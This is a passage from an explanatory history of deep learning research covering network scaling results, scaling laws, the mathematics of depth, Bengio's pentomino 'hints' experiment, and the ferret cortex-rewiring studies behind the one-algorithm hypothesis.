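A different test produced the figure that most impressed outsiders. Le and colleagues started with a network that had learned features from both YouTube and ImageNet pictures, added a classifier on top, and trained the whole network on labelled ImageNet images in about 22,000 categories. It then named the right category for 15.8 percent of new images, a relative improvement of 70 percent over the previous best of 9.3 percent. A random guess would have been right less than 0.005 percent of the time.

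In MIT Technology Review, Hof wrote that the system had correctly categorised objects in the YouTube images 16 percent of the time. That score was impossible because nobody had labelled the YouTube frames, so there were no correct answers to compare with the system's. The mistake made the system's learning sound much closer to human learning than it was. A reader could conclude that the network had learned thousands of categories by watching videos, when it had learned them from millions of labelled photographs.

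Press reports also overstated the number of computers by a factor of 16. The text of Markoff's June article correctly referred to 16,000 processors, but the headline called them computers, as did Smithsonian Magazine's *With No Human Supervision, 16,000 Computers Learn to Recognize Cats*. In November Markoff himself wrote of "a cluster of 16,000 computers". MIT Technology Review gave the correct count in 2014.

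Le and colleagues also trained the same network on the labelled images from random starting weights, without unsupervised pre-training. It scored 13.6 percent, which was already 4.3 points above the earlier record, so pre-training added only 2.2 points of their 6.5-point improvement. Pre-training mattered more on an older version of ImageNet with about 10,000 categories. There the network scored 19.2 percent with it and 16.1 percent without it, compared with an earlier record of 16.7 percent.

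These results did not isolate the effect of size, because the Google network differed from its rivals in design, data and computation as well as in its number of weights. The team did vary the number of detectors at each position, which comes closer to a test of size, but accuracy on faces changed only slightly.

### A bigger network that did worse

A year later, a Stanford group that included Ng trained a network with the same design as Google's, and roughly the same size, on three machines with four graphics processors each (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013, *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*). MIT Technology Review put the cost of the system at $20,000, a fiftieth of the cost of Google's.

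Training a network across several machines had been difficult because communication between them was slow. A graphics processor could compute the corrections to 250 million weights in milliseconds per image, but sending those weights to another machine over an ordinary network took at least eight seconds. Coates and colleagues used much faster connections and gave each processor one region of the image, so each processor mostly used data it already had. With 16 machines, they could train a network of 11 billion weights in about three days.

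They tested its units much as Le and colleagues had. The table shows the accuracy of the best unit for each kind of object. Guessing would have been about 65 percent accurate for each kind.

| Object | Le and colleagues, 1 billion weights | Coates and colleagues, 1.8 billion | Coates and colleagues, 11 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 81.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |
| Human bodies | 76.7% | 80.2% | 74.5% |
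| Cats | 74.8% | 73.0% | 69.4% |

The largest network did worse than the 1.8-billion-weight network on all three. Coates and colleagues called this surprising and said they had not found a design that made good use of the extra size. Further tuning helped only slightly.

This result contradicts a simple reading of Hinton's claim, but it is weaker evidence against scaling than it looks. The two Stanford networks differed in the width of their detectors as well as their number of weights, and both learned from the same 10 million images, so the larger network had no extra data. The test also scored one unit at a time. If a larger network spreads what it has learned about cats over more units, its best single unit may get worse even as the whole layer improves. Coates and colleagues did not report a test of the whole layer.

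Other researchers still built larger networks. *Large-Scale Deep Learning on the YFCC100M Dataset* (2015) describes a network of similar design with more than 15 billion weights, trained on a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

### Why Bengio expected AI to need much larger networks

In his 2013 paper on the future of deep learning, Bengio gave two reasons for thinking that networks would have to grow enormously. He defined AI as understanding the world about as competently as people do, which he said would take many times more knowledge than the networks of the day could hold. He also pointed to a growing number of experiments in which larger networks worked better, as long as a technique such as dropout kept them from memorising their training data.

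The first reason is a good argument that small networks would not be enough, but it does not show that large ones would be, because a system could store everything a physicist knows without being able to do physics. The second is an extrapolation from recognition tasks, so its value depended on whether the trend would continue.

Bengio also worried about how to train such networks. Computers were gaining power mainly by doing more things at once, but the usual training method works in sequence. The program processes a small batch of examples, corrects the weights, and needs the corrected weights before it can start the next batch, so a thousand machines cannot simply do a thousand steps at once. To use many machines at once, Google let copies of the network run slightly out of step, but Bengio thought this still wasted much of the hardware because the machines had to keep exchanging weights.

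His own proposal was conditional computation, in which a network uses only the parts it needs for a given input, whereas an ordinary neural network uses nearly all its weights every time. He took the idea from decision trees. A decision tree can sort an input into one of 1,024 groups with only ten yes-or-no questions, because each answer rules out half of the remaining groups.

In Bengio's design, some units would act as gates. A gate multiplies the outputs of a group of other units, so when the gate's value is exactly zero, the program can skip the group. Suppose a network has 100 groups of 1,000 units and each input opens five gates. The program then computes 5,000 units instead of 100,000. Unlike the branches of a tree, the groups can also be combined, and there are about 75 million ways to choose five of the 100.

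The hard part is learning which gates to open. If a gate stays shut, the network gets no information about whether opening it would have helped. Bengio suggested adding randomness so that the network would sometimes try groups it would otherwise ignore. He also expected rarely used groups to need more data, since they would be trained on fewer examples. *Exponentially Increasing the Capacity-to-Computation Ratio for Conditional Computation in Deep Learning* (2014) addressed how to add capacity without adding as much computation.

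By 2022 the idea was being used in language models called mixtures of experts, which send each piece of text through only a few of their many sub-networks. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, mention one with 1.7 trillion weights. They also cite evidence that the computational benefit shrinks as models get very large, although they thought the study behind it might have underestimated that benefit.

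### The contrary evidence from Bengio's laboratory

Bengio was optimistic about size even though he had just published evidence against it. In *Big Neural Networks Waste Capacity*, Dauphin and Bengio (2013) trained networks with between 1,000 and 15,000 hidden units (the units between input and output) on the 1.2 million training images from the 2010 ImageNet contest. They counted mistakes on those same images and found that the big networks had trouble learning them, whereas most researchers feared that a big network would memorise them.

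They measured how many training errors each additional hidden unit removes, which they called the return on investment. The following figures are invented to show the calculation.

| Hidden units | Training errors | Errors removed per added unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 365,000 | |
| 2,000 | 315,000 | 50,000 ÷ 1,000 = 50 |
| 5,000 | 300,000 | 15,000 ÷ 3,000 = 5 |
| 7,000 | 298,600 | 1,400 ÷ 2,000 = 0.7 |

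A return of one, meaning one training error removed per added unit, is a very low standard. A programmer could reach it without any learning by making each new unit store one image that the network gets wrong, together with its correct label, though such a unit would be useless for new images. In the experiment, the return fell by a factor of about ten between 1,000 and 2,000 units and was below one beyond 5,000.

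The larger networks could have done better. A network with 15,000 units can copy one with 5,000 and use the other 10,000 units to memorize 10,000 training examples that the smaller network gets wrong. Weights that do this exist, so the training procedure must have failed to find them in the time allowed. Dauphin and Bengio drew the same conclusion and blamed gradient descent, the usual procedure of correcting all the weights in small steps.

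This procedure ignores how the corrections affect one another, which does more harm in a larger network because more weights interact. The error can then resemble a long, narrow valley. If the sides curve 100 times as sharply as the floor, the steps must be small enough not to overshoot the sides, and progress along the floor takes roughly 100 times as long as in a round bowl. Dauphin and Bengio stopped after 300 passes through the data, when a large network might still have been moving slowly along such a valley, but they could not rule out that it had settled in a poor solution instead.

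The experiment also used several methods that the 2012 ImageNet winner had already abandoned. Its networks had a single hidden layer, used the older S-shaped curve, and received counts of 1,000 hand-designed visual features instead of pixels. The experiment therefore showed that one way of training one kind of network wasted added units. The researchers claimed little more than that, though they did expect the problem to get worse in deeper networks.

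Bengio repeated the finding in the same paper in which he argued for larger models. The finding is compatible with that argument because a larger network can perform better than a smaller one and still be a poor use of the extra computation. He concluded that the computation needed for training would probably rise much faster than the amount a network learned, unless training methods improved. His position was more careful than Hinton's and turned out to be more accurate.

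### From labelled images to predicted text

Unsupervised pre-training, the part of the Google experiment that had attracted the most attention, soon lost its importance. By 2013 Bengio was reporting that networks could sometimes do as well without it if they had enough labelled data, better starting weights and units that compute max(0, x). For several years, progress came mainly from supervised learning.

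Learning without labels returned as text prediction. Engineers train a network to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a stretch of text. The text itself supplies the right answer, as the picture does for an autoencoder, so the training data can include a large part of what people have written. Engineers now call this stage pre-training too, although it trains the whole network at once and often accounts for most of the computation.

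It also made a proper test of scaling possible. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained networks with as few as 768 weights and as many as 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text. They measured the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. The loss is zero for a perfect prediction, 0.69 for a probability of one half, and 2.30 for a probability of one tenth.

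When neither data nor network size held the training back, the loss followed a simple formula:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

C is the amount of computation, or compute, and C₀ is a constant. Using ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11 percent. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much.

It is hard to tell from the loss alone whether an 11 percent reduction is large. A hypothetical network with a loss of 3.0 gives the correct token a typical probability of 5 percent. With ten times the compute, the loss falls to 2.67 and the probability rises to 6.9 percent. With a hundred times the compute, the loss is 2.38 and the probability is 9.2 percent. The typical probability has nearly doubled, but the formula does not show whether the network can solve problems it could not solve before.

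Kaplan and colleagues found that the trend held over many orders of magnitude and that the network's shape mattered little. One network with 6 layers came within 3 percent of the loss of another with 48. They saw no sign of the trend ending, although they noted that it had to flatten before the loss reached zero. Their results gave Hinton's claim that bigger networks would keep getting better the kind of evidence he had lacked in 2012, but the rate of improvement they measured was rather discouraging.

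Easier training may explain why these networks did not waste their capacity as Dauphin and Bengio's had, though no single experiment compares the two directly. Kaplan and colleagues mostly used Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, and a newer type of network called the transformer. Both make large networks easier to train, which fits Dauphin and Bengio's diagnosis.

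Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that researchers had been increasing the size of networks too much and the amount of training text too little. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that for ten times the compute, the network should grow 5.5 times and the text only 1.8 times. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 networks and concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for reducing the step size in all their runs, which made training on smaller amounts of text look less effective than it was.

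They described the loss with a formula that separates its sources:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The second term shrinks as the network grows and the third as the text grows, so enlarging only the network or only the text eventually stops helping. E remains no matter what network is built, because it represents the unpredictability of language, and even a perfect reader cannot always guess the next word.

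To test the formula, the team trained a network called Chinchilla with 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens. An earlier DeepMind network, Gopher, had used the same compute to train 280 billion weights on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and beat Gopher on most tests. It answered 67.5 percent of questions correctly on a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, over 7 points better than Gopher. Networks needed more data as well as more weights to improve. Coates and colleagues' 11-billion-weight network, which had no more data than the smaller one, may also have had too little data for its size.

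Later work has mostly confirmed the slow rate. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) finds an exponent of about 0.05 in nearly all studies that fit a curve without the constant E. It also describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of computer code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI's forecast was of the loss, not of what the model would be able to do. No theorem guarantees that scaling laws will continue to hold, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats them as local descriptions of experiments, with slopes that can differ from one setting to another.

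### The growth of compute and the cost of answers

Improvement at this rate was possible only because compute grew enormously. The 64 graphics processors that Coates and colleagues used could each perform about a trillion operations a second, so together they could have done at most 1.7 × 10^19 operations in three days. Eight years later, training Gopher took 5.76 × 10^23 operations, about 35,000 times as many. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models was growing four to five times a year. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about a year and a half.

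Forecasts based on the size of the brain were less accurate. In June 2012 David Bader, a computing expert at Georgia Tech, told Markoff that a model the size of the full human visual cortex might be possible by the end of the decade. Le and colleagues put the visual cortex at a million times the size of their network, which would mean about 10^15 connections. The 1.7-trillion-weight network that Hoffmann and colleagues mention is still nearly 600 times smaller. The comparison was always unreliable, since Dean and Ng's estimate for the entire brain was only a tenth of Le and colleagues' figure for the visual cortex.

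Since 2025 the argument over diminishing returns has increasingly concerned the computation needed to use networks as well as to train them. A network performs about two operations per weight for each token it reads or writes, so Chinchilla takes roughly a quarter as much computation to run as Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended about 20 training tokens per weight, without accounting for the computation needed to run the network afterward. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but that developers now deliberately train small models on far more text because small models take little computation to run.

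Developers have also found that a model often does better when it works through a problem at length before answering. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who had called the returns in the scaling laws very poor, argued in 2025 that this changes the economics. A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but it pays for longer reasoning with every answer, so gains from longer reasoning may be much harder to afford on a large scale.

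Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task. Ord could still be right, because he was concerned with the cost of reaching a new level of ability, while Epoch AI measured the cost of a level that models had already reached. Rapidly falling prices are a good reason to doubt that a human-level system would stay too expensive to use, but they are much weaker evidence that more compute will produce one.

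## The mathematics of depth and a test of abstract learning

Experiments on size can show that a bigger network makes fewer errors, but not why its units should be arranged in many layers. Bengio thought that only a deep network could efficiently compute the abstract concepts needed for AI. His group in Montreal tried to support this view with mathematics, and also built a task that deep networks of the time could hardly learn.

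Depth raises three separate questions. Can any choice of weights make a network compute the desired function? How many units does that take? Will training find those weights? People who argued about deep learning in 2013 often used an answer to one of these questions to draw conclusions about another.

### What one hidden layer can represent

Mathematicians had settled whether suitable weights exist long before. Ba and Caruana (2013), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, cite a 1989 proof by George Cybenko that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any boundary between categories if the layer is large enough. This is a form of the universal approximation theorem. Let f be any continuous function of d inputs, each between 0 and 1, and let ε be any positive margin of error, however small. Then there are a number N and a set of weights such that

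|Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ · x + bᵢ) − f(x)| < ε for every input x.

The sum runs over N hidden units. Unit i has input weights wᵢ, an added constant bᵢ and an output weight aᵢ, and σ is the S-shaped curve.

With one input it is easy to see why this works. If the weight is very large, the S-shaped curve becomes almost a vertical step, and bᵢ determines where the step comes. Many such steps add up to a staircase that can follow any continuous curve. If the curve rises steadily from 0 to 1, a staircase of 100 steps stays within 0.01 of it.

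However, the theorem puts no limit on N. A grid that divides each input into ten parts has 100 cells for two inputs and ten billion for ten inputs. A small photograph has thousands of inputs, so a network that needed a unit for every cell would be impossible to build. The theorem also gives no method for finding the weights. A table listing the right answer to every possible question could represent any function too, so being able to represent any function doesn't show how to build an intelligent machine.

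The theorem could not settle the dispute between Marcus and the advocates of deep learning, because Marcus had already accepted that neuron-like units could in principle manipulate symbols. He doubted that training would produce this ability.

### Why more layers can need fewer units

In *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima*, Bengio (2012) compared a deep network to a well-written computer program. Programmers divide their work into small routines that can call one another, so they write each routine once and use it in many places. Similarly, an edge detector in an early layer of a deep network can contribute to detectors for wheels, windows and letters. A network with only one hidden layer has to assemble every object directly from the edges.

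Factoring makes some algebraic expressions similarly compact. Computing (a + b)(c + d)(e + f) takes three additions and two multiplications, but multiplying out the brackets gives a sum of eight terms. With twenty brackets, the sum has more than a million terms. In 2011, Bengio and a colleague proved that some families of polynomials need exponentially fewer units in a deep network that adds and multiplies than in a shallow one.

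Practical networks did not work that way, and earlier proofs about logic gates did not apply to them either. In *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks* (2013), Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio therefore studied networks of units that compute max(0, x), the kind used in the ImageNet winner. A graph of such a network's output against a single input consists of straight pieces joined at bends. The researchers counted these pieces because having more of them lets the graph follow a more complicated curve.

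A unit in a single hidden layer adds at most one bend, at the point where its total crosses zero. With one input, n units therefore give at most n + 1 pieces. With two inputs, each unit's bend lies along a straight line in the plane, and n lines divide the plane into at most n(n − 1)/2 + n + 1 regions. Three lines make at most seven regions, and 20 lines make at most 211.

More layers can produce far more pieces by folding. Take an input x between 0 and 1 and two units that compute

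h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − ½).

The next layer receives the combination 2h₁ − 4h₂. If x is below ½, the second unit gives 0 and the combination is 2x. If x is above ½, the combination is 2x − 4(x − ½) = 2 − 2x. As x increases from 0 to 1, the result rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0, as if the layer had folded the interval in half and stretched it back to its original length. The inputs 0.25 and 0.75, for example, both become 0.5.

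A second pair of units can fold the result again. The inputs ⅛, ⅜, ⅝ and ⅞ become ¼, ¾, ¾ and ¼ after one fold, and all four become ½ after two. The graph now has four straight pieces, and every further fold doubles the number, just as each time a strip of paper is folded in half, a single punch makes twice as many holes. Ten layers of two units each, or 20 units in total, produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces. A single hidden layer needs at least 1,023 units to produce as many.

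Pascanu and colleagues generalised this comparison to networks with n₀ inputs and k layers of n units. Ignoring constant factors, they showed that such a network can have at least ⌊n/n₀⌋^(k−1) · n^(n₀) regions, where the brackets mean rounding down. A single layer with the same total number of units has at most k^(n₀) · n^(n₀). With two inputs and five layers of ten units, the first factor is 5⁴ = 625 for the deep network and 5² = 25 for the shallow one. For networks of fixed width, the proof guarantees that adding layers will eventually give the deep network more regions only if each layer has at least twice as many units as there are inputs. Image networks usually don't meet that condition, because they have many inputs and their layers shrink toward the output.

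The number of pieces is also an imperfect measure of a network's flexibility, because the 1,024 pieces of the folded graph are copies of one another, and training can't adjust one without changing others. No network of 20 units could produce a curve with 1,024 unrelated slopes. Pascanu and colleagues considered the dependence between pieces an advantage, because a network that could set every piece separately would memorise its training data. But it is an advantage only if the problem has repeated structure for the layers to exploit. Pictures made of parts probably have such structure. In 2013 it was much less clear whether common sense or planning did, and the geometric argument could not answer that question.

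### Shallow networks that imitate deep ones

Shallow networks scored worse in practice than deep ones of the same size, as expected if depth makes networks more efficient. But Ba and Caruana found that the gap was at least partly due to how the shallow networks were trained. They first trained deep networks to identify the sounds that make up words in a collection of recorded speech. Then they trained networks with one hidden layer to imitate the deep ones.

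Ba and Caruana discarded the original labels and trained the shallow network to reproduce the scores that a deep network gave to each of 183 categories. A label only identifies the correct category, but the scores for a "b" might also show that the sound was close to a "p" and nothing like an "s". To get better scores to copy, they averaged those of nine deep convolutional networks.

| Network | Training | Weights | Error |
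|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 8,000 units | Original labels | 12 million | 23.1% |
| One hidden layer, 400,000 units | Original labels | 180 million | 23.6% |
| Three hidden layers | Original labels | 12 million | 21.9% |
| Convolutional, deep | Original labels | 13 million | 19.5% |
| Nine deep convolutional networks combined | Original labels | 125 million | 18.5% |
| One hidden layer, 8,000 units | Imitation | 12 million | 21.6% |
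| One hidden layer, 400,000 units | Imitation | 180 million | 20.0% |

The small imitator did slightly better than the three-layer network with the same number of weights. It was trained on no extra recordings, so the shallow network must already have been capable of doing at least that well, with weights that training on the labels had failed to find. Ba and Caruana concluded that deep learning might work well partly because deep networks suited the training methods of the day.

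This result undermines the inference that deep networks score higher because they compute something too complicated for a shallow network. It is consistent with the folding argument, which shows only that some functions take much less computation with a deep network. Nobody had shown that recognising speech sounds was one of those functions. The experiment also still needed a deep network, which had to learn the task before a shallow one could copy it.

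The results on images were less favourable to shallow networks. On small photographs of ten kinds of object, Ba and Caruana's shallow imitator reached an error rate of 14.2 percent, compared with 11.0 percent for the combined deep networks it copied. It needed many more weights than the deep networks, and it also needed a convolutional layer, because networks without convolution did badly at any depth. A later paper, *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (2016), found that imitation worked less well on these images than on speech, and concluded that the networks do need to be both deep and convolutional. Depth therefore seems to do more than make training easier, at least for vision.

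### Three shapes in a picture

Bengio thought depth could also make training harder. His 2012 paper cites experiments in which networks trained from random weights got worse as researchers added layers. When his group trained hundreds of networks on the same task, no two arrived at the same solution. He suspected that many had become stuck in what he called an effective local minimum, a set of weights from which small corrections no longer bring visible progress, although much better weights exist.

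Gülçehre and Bengio (2013), in *Knowledge Matters*, designed a task to show this problem. Each image is black and white, measures 64 by 64 pixels and contains three pentominoes, shapes made of five joined squares. There are ten kinds, and a mirror image can count as a different kind. Each shape appears in one of 64 blocks, at one of two sizes, rotated by a multiple of 90 degrees. The learner has to decide whether all three shapes are the same kind. Guessing gives an error rate of 50 percent.

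They tried the standard machine learning methods, several neural networks, and a two-part network designed for the problem. The lower part of this network applied the same small network to each of the 64 blocks and produced 11 numbers per block. The upper part took all 704 numbers and gave the answer. In one version, they trained the lower part separately to identify the shape in each block or report that the block was empty. They called this extra information "hints". The table shows the error on new images for three training set sizes.

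| Method | 20,000 examples | 40,000 | 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 50.2% | 50.2% | 49.6% |
| Decision tree | 48.6% | 49.4% | 49.9% |
| Ordinary network, fully connected | 49.3% | 49.9% | 50.1% |
| Convolutional network | 49.8% | 49.8% | 49.8% |
| Convolutional network with "maxout" units | 49.5% | 50.1% | 44.6% |
| Two-part network, unsupervised pre-training | 49.7% | 49.7% | 49.7% |
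| Two-part network, no hints | 48.6% | 36.0% | 12.4% |
| Two-part network, hints | 30.7% | 3.1% | 0.01% |

Most methods did no better than a coin toss, and some had memorised their training images almost perfectly. With hints, the two-part network misclassified about one image in 10,000.

Each half of the task was easy to learn on its own. The lower part of the network learned to identify the shapes in one pass through 40,000 images. When Gülçehre and Bengio supplied the kind of shape in each block instead of the pictures, a network with one hidden layer learned the comparison perfectly. The difficulty came from learning both halves at once from a yes-or-no answer. Knowing one of the shapes gives no clue to the answer, so beginning to recognise shapes does little to improve a network's answers until it can also compare them.

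Another experiment separates what a network can represent from what training finds. The researchers gave a two-part network hints for one pass through the data, after which it still got 39 percent of new images wrong. They then removed the hints and continued training with only the yes-or-no answers. By the eighteenth pass, its error was zero. The same network did not reach zero error without the initial hints. Suitable weights therefore existed for a network of that size, but training from random weights had not found them.

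Gülçehre and Bengio overstated their result when they claimed, in the abstract of the conference version, that all other algorithms did no better than chance. Even without hints, the two-part network reached 12.4 percent error, and extensive tuning reduced this to 6.7 percent. That network had a lot of prior knowledge built in, because its blocks exactly matched the way the program had drawn the images. But the 2016 journal version added an ordinary network that had a different type of unit and no such advantage, and this network reached 31.85 percent error on 80,000 examples.

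It is also doubtful that all these networks were stuck in local minima. Without hints, the two-part network made no errors on its training images at any of the three dataset sizes, and its error on new images fell rapidly as the data grew. That looks more like a shortage of examples than a failure of optimization. Gülçehre and Bengio replied with an experiment that kept giving the network new images. After more than a million, it still got 27.5 percent wrong. Eight times as much data did not help an ordinary network either. They made a good case that adding data alone was a very inefficient solution, but a weaker case that local minima caused the problem.

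### Language and culture as a source of hints

Bengio's larger purpose in studying hints was to explain how people learn abstract ideas that need many steps of computation. If the brain also learns by making small changes to its connections, it should get stuck too, particularly on such ideas. Bengio proposed that people learn them because other people help.

People can't copy each other's connection strengths, since each strength means something only in combination with a vast number of others, but they can look at the same scene while one talks about it. If an adult points to an animal and calls it dangerous, a child who tries to predict what adults will say must develop some internal feature that distinguishes dangerous animals from harmless ones. The word then works like a label for a concept deep inside the network, much as the names of the shapes did in the pentomino task. Later the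 child can use that concept to learn harder ones.

This explains how ideas spread, and Bengio turned to evolution to explain where they come from. A thousand people searching separately can find a good idea at most a thousand times faster than one person. People who exchange ideas can also combine their partial solutions. If the parts could be improved independently, the search might become exponentially faster. Bengio admitted that they can't, because an idea's value depends on other ideas, but he still expected a large gain.

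He presented all this as hypotheses and acknowledged that the ones about people would be difficult to test. He noted that raising a primate without guidance from others would be a relevant experiment, but that the deprivation itself might explain a poor result.

The pentomino experiment supports only a small part of the theory. It shows that intermediate labels can make a task learnable for a network, but it doesn't show that human brains face the same obstacle. The network also received many more hints than any child does. With 64 labelled blocks in each of 40,000 images, its lower part had 2.56 million correct answers to learn from. As Gülçehre and Bengio pointed out, people who find the task easy have had years of experience with shapes, so their ability is weak evidence of how a lone human learner would do.

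Still, the theory seriously challenged Hinton's hope that a machine could learn mostly by watching the world through a camera. Unsupervised pre-training did not help on the pentomino task. If Bengio was right, a machine would need access to what people had already worked out. He suggested that it might get this access by learning to predict what people say. Language models now do this on an enormous scale, although most of their training text comes without the shared scene that he thought important.

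### Easier training, and a proof about hints

The obstacle that worried Bengio in 2012 soon became smaller. If each of 20 layers halves the correction signal as it travels back, only about a millionth of it reaches the bottom. If each layer multiplies the signal by 1.5, it grows more than 3,000 times. The signal stays usable when the starting weights are sized so that each layer multiplies it by a number close to one. The better starting weights that Bengio mentioned in 2013 helped make pre-training unnecessary in this way.

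Normalisation helped keep the signals in range during training as well as at the start. The pentomino networks already used a version of it. For each unit between the two parts, the program subtracted the unit's average output over a batch of images and divided by its standard deviation. Without this step, even the network with hints failed. A related method, batch normalisation, became standard in image networks after 2015.

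Skip connections dealt with a different problem. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft found that an ordinary network with 56 layers made more errors on its own training images than one with 20. The extra layers could have passed the smaller network's result along unchanged, so training had missed a better solution, as it had in Dauphin and Bengio's wide networks. The Microsoft team changed each block of layers from computing F(x) to computing x + F(x). A block with nothing useful to add now only has to make F(x) zero, and the correction signal can travel backward along the added x without shrinking. The team trained networks of up to 152 layers this way for the ImageNet contest.

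Researchers also changed their minds about local minima. In the journal version of their paper, Gülçehre and Bengio noted recent work suggesting that local minima were not usually why training stalled. At a local minimum, the error rises in every direction, which is unlikely with millions of weights. Training may instead slow down near a saddle point, where the error rises in some directions and falls in others.

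*A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning* (2018) reports that newer training techniques completely solved the pentomino task without hints. The 2013 scores therefore did not reflect a permanent limit on deep learning.

The more general idea, that intermediate steps can make a hard task learnable, has held up much better and is now supported by proofs about parity problems. In these, the input is a string of zeros and ones, and the answer is whether the number of ones at certain hidden positions is odd or even. A string of 40 digits has about a trillion possible sets of hidden positions. A guess at the set that is wrong about just one position gives the right answer only half the time, no better than chance. Gradient descent depends on partial improvements, and here there are almost none.

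Now suppose the hidden positions are 3, 8, 21 and 30, and the training examples also include the parity of positions 3 and 8 and the parity of positions 21 and 30. Each of these intermediate answers depends on only two positions, and there are only 780 possible pairs. The final answer depends only on the two intermediate ones. Larger sets need more steps, but no step is harder than these.

Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua proved in 2022 that intermediate supervision of this kind can make otherwise unlearnable tasks learnable, provided the task breaks down into a manageable number of simple steps that each use only a few earlier results. Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki later proved a similar result for a simple transformer learning parity. If training supplies the correct intermediate answers, the transformer needs only one weight update, whereas gradient methods without those answers need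 a very large number.

These limits apply only to one way of learning. An ordinary program can find the hidden positions from clean examples by solving a set of linear equations, which gives some support to Marcus's view that different problems need different tools. The proofs also assume that somebody already knows the right steps and supplies them. Language models can learn many such steps from textbooks and worked solutions. For a problem that nobody has solved, the learner has to discover the steps itself, and neither the pentomino experiment nor the parity proofs show how it could.

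## Evidence from the brain

People work out steps that nobody has taught them, so at least one physical system, the brain, can do this. In 2013 both sides of the debate appealed to the brain. Ng hoped that it learned in a way simple enough for a programmer to find and copy. Hawkins had the same hope, but thought that deep learning researchers were copying the wrong things about the brain.

### The one-algorithm hypothesis

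In slides for a talk dated January 2013, Ng called deep learning "our best shot at progress towards real AI". He supported this with what he called the "one learning algorithm" hypothesis. On this view, the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, uses the same learning procedure throughout, and a region becomes visual or auditory because of the signals that reach it. If that is right, a programmer who found the procedure could use it for pictures, sound and touch.

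The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle had proposed something similar in 1978, because the cortex looks much the same from one area to the next. Hawkins, deep learning's best-known biological critic, brought the idea to a wide audience with his 2004 book *On Intelligence*. As AI Newsletter (2005) summarised it, he claimed that all parts of the neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the human cortex, work on the same principles. In *Inside a big bet on future machine intelligence* (2014), Ng, one of deep learning's leading advocates, credited Hawkins with popularising the hypothesis. According to the forum post *Even when contrarians win, they lose*, the idea had pushed Ng as a young researcher toward work that might lead to general AI.

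### Ferrets that saw with auditory cortex

Ng's slides cite two animal experiments, one on the auditory cortex and one on the area that handles touch. The better-known work, by Mriganka Sur's group at MIT, is on ferrets.

Signals from the eyes and ears reach the cortex through relay stations in the thalamus, deep in the brain. Sur's group wanted to send signals from the eye into the relay for sound. The review *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes the surgery, which takes place around birth. The surgeon destroys the upper layers of the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure where many fibres from the retina normally end, and cuts the tract that carries sound signals to the auditory relay. Fibres from the retina then grow into the auditory relay, which has lost its usual input. The surgeon does not touch the auditory cortex.

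Roe, Pallas and colleagues (1992), in *Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets*, studied how neurons in the auditory cortex of the rewired ferrets responded to visual input. This was the experiment Ng cited. In *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*, the same group found that the region contained a map of the retina where a normal ferret has a map of sound frequency. The change is substantial because the retina is two-dimensional, while sound frequency varies along a single dimension. Later, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur reported in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* that neurons preferring lines at the same angle were grouped together, as they are in visual cortex, although the arrangement was less orderly.

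None of this proved that the ferrets could see with the region, so in 2000 the group tested ferrets that had been rewired on only one side of the brain. The ferrets learned to go to one spout for a light and another for a sound, with the lights placed where the normal side of the brain processed them. When the researchers then flashed lights in the part of the visual field that only the rewired pathway covered, the ferrets went to the spout for light.

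*Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) reviews the tests that tied this ability to the auditory cortex. Destroying the ordinary visual relay on the rewired side made no significant difference. When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets largely stopped responding to the lights but still responded to sounds. The ferrets could also tell coarse stripes from finer ones through the rewired pathway, but this vision was less sharp than normal. Nobody showed that they could recognise an object with it. Sur was careful about the medical implications, telling Reuters that other areas could take over from a lost visual cortex "in principle, but not in practice" (Bioprocess Online, 2000).

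### From flexible cortex to a single algorithm

Ng's slides summarise the result as "Auditory cortex learns to see". This is a fair headline, but it leaves open whether the tissue acquired a new ability or applied an existing one to new signals.

Makin and Krakauer argue that the cortex handles new inputs with abilities it already had, and that no part of it, even in a newborn, can take on whatever job it is given. Auditory and visual cortex already have similar circuits, in which input from the thalamus arrives in one layer, neighbouring cells amplify it, and other cells inhibit it. In their view, the rewired ferrets used a general operation, detecting a signal, on an unusual input. They also point out that babies who have a stroke around birth often have lifelong impairments. When such children recover normal language, it usually moves to the matching areas on the other side of the brain,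 which already take some part in language in healthy people. If any piece of cortex could learn anything, recovery should be better and the new location less predictable.

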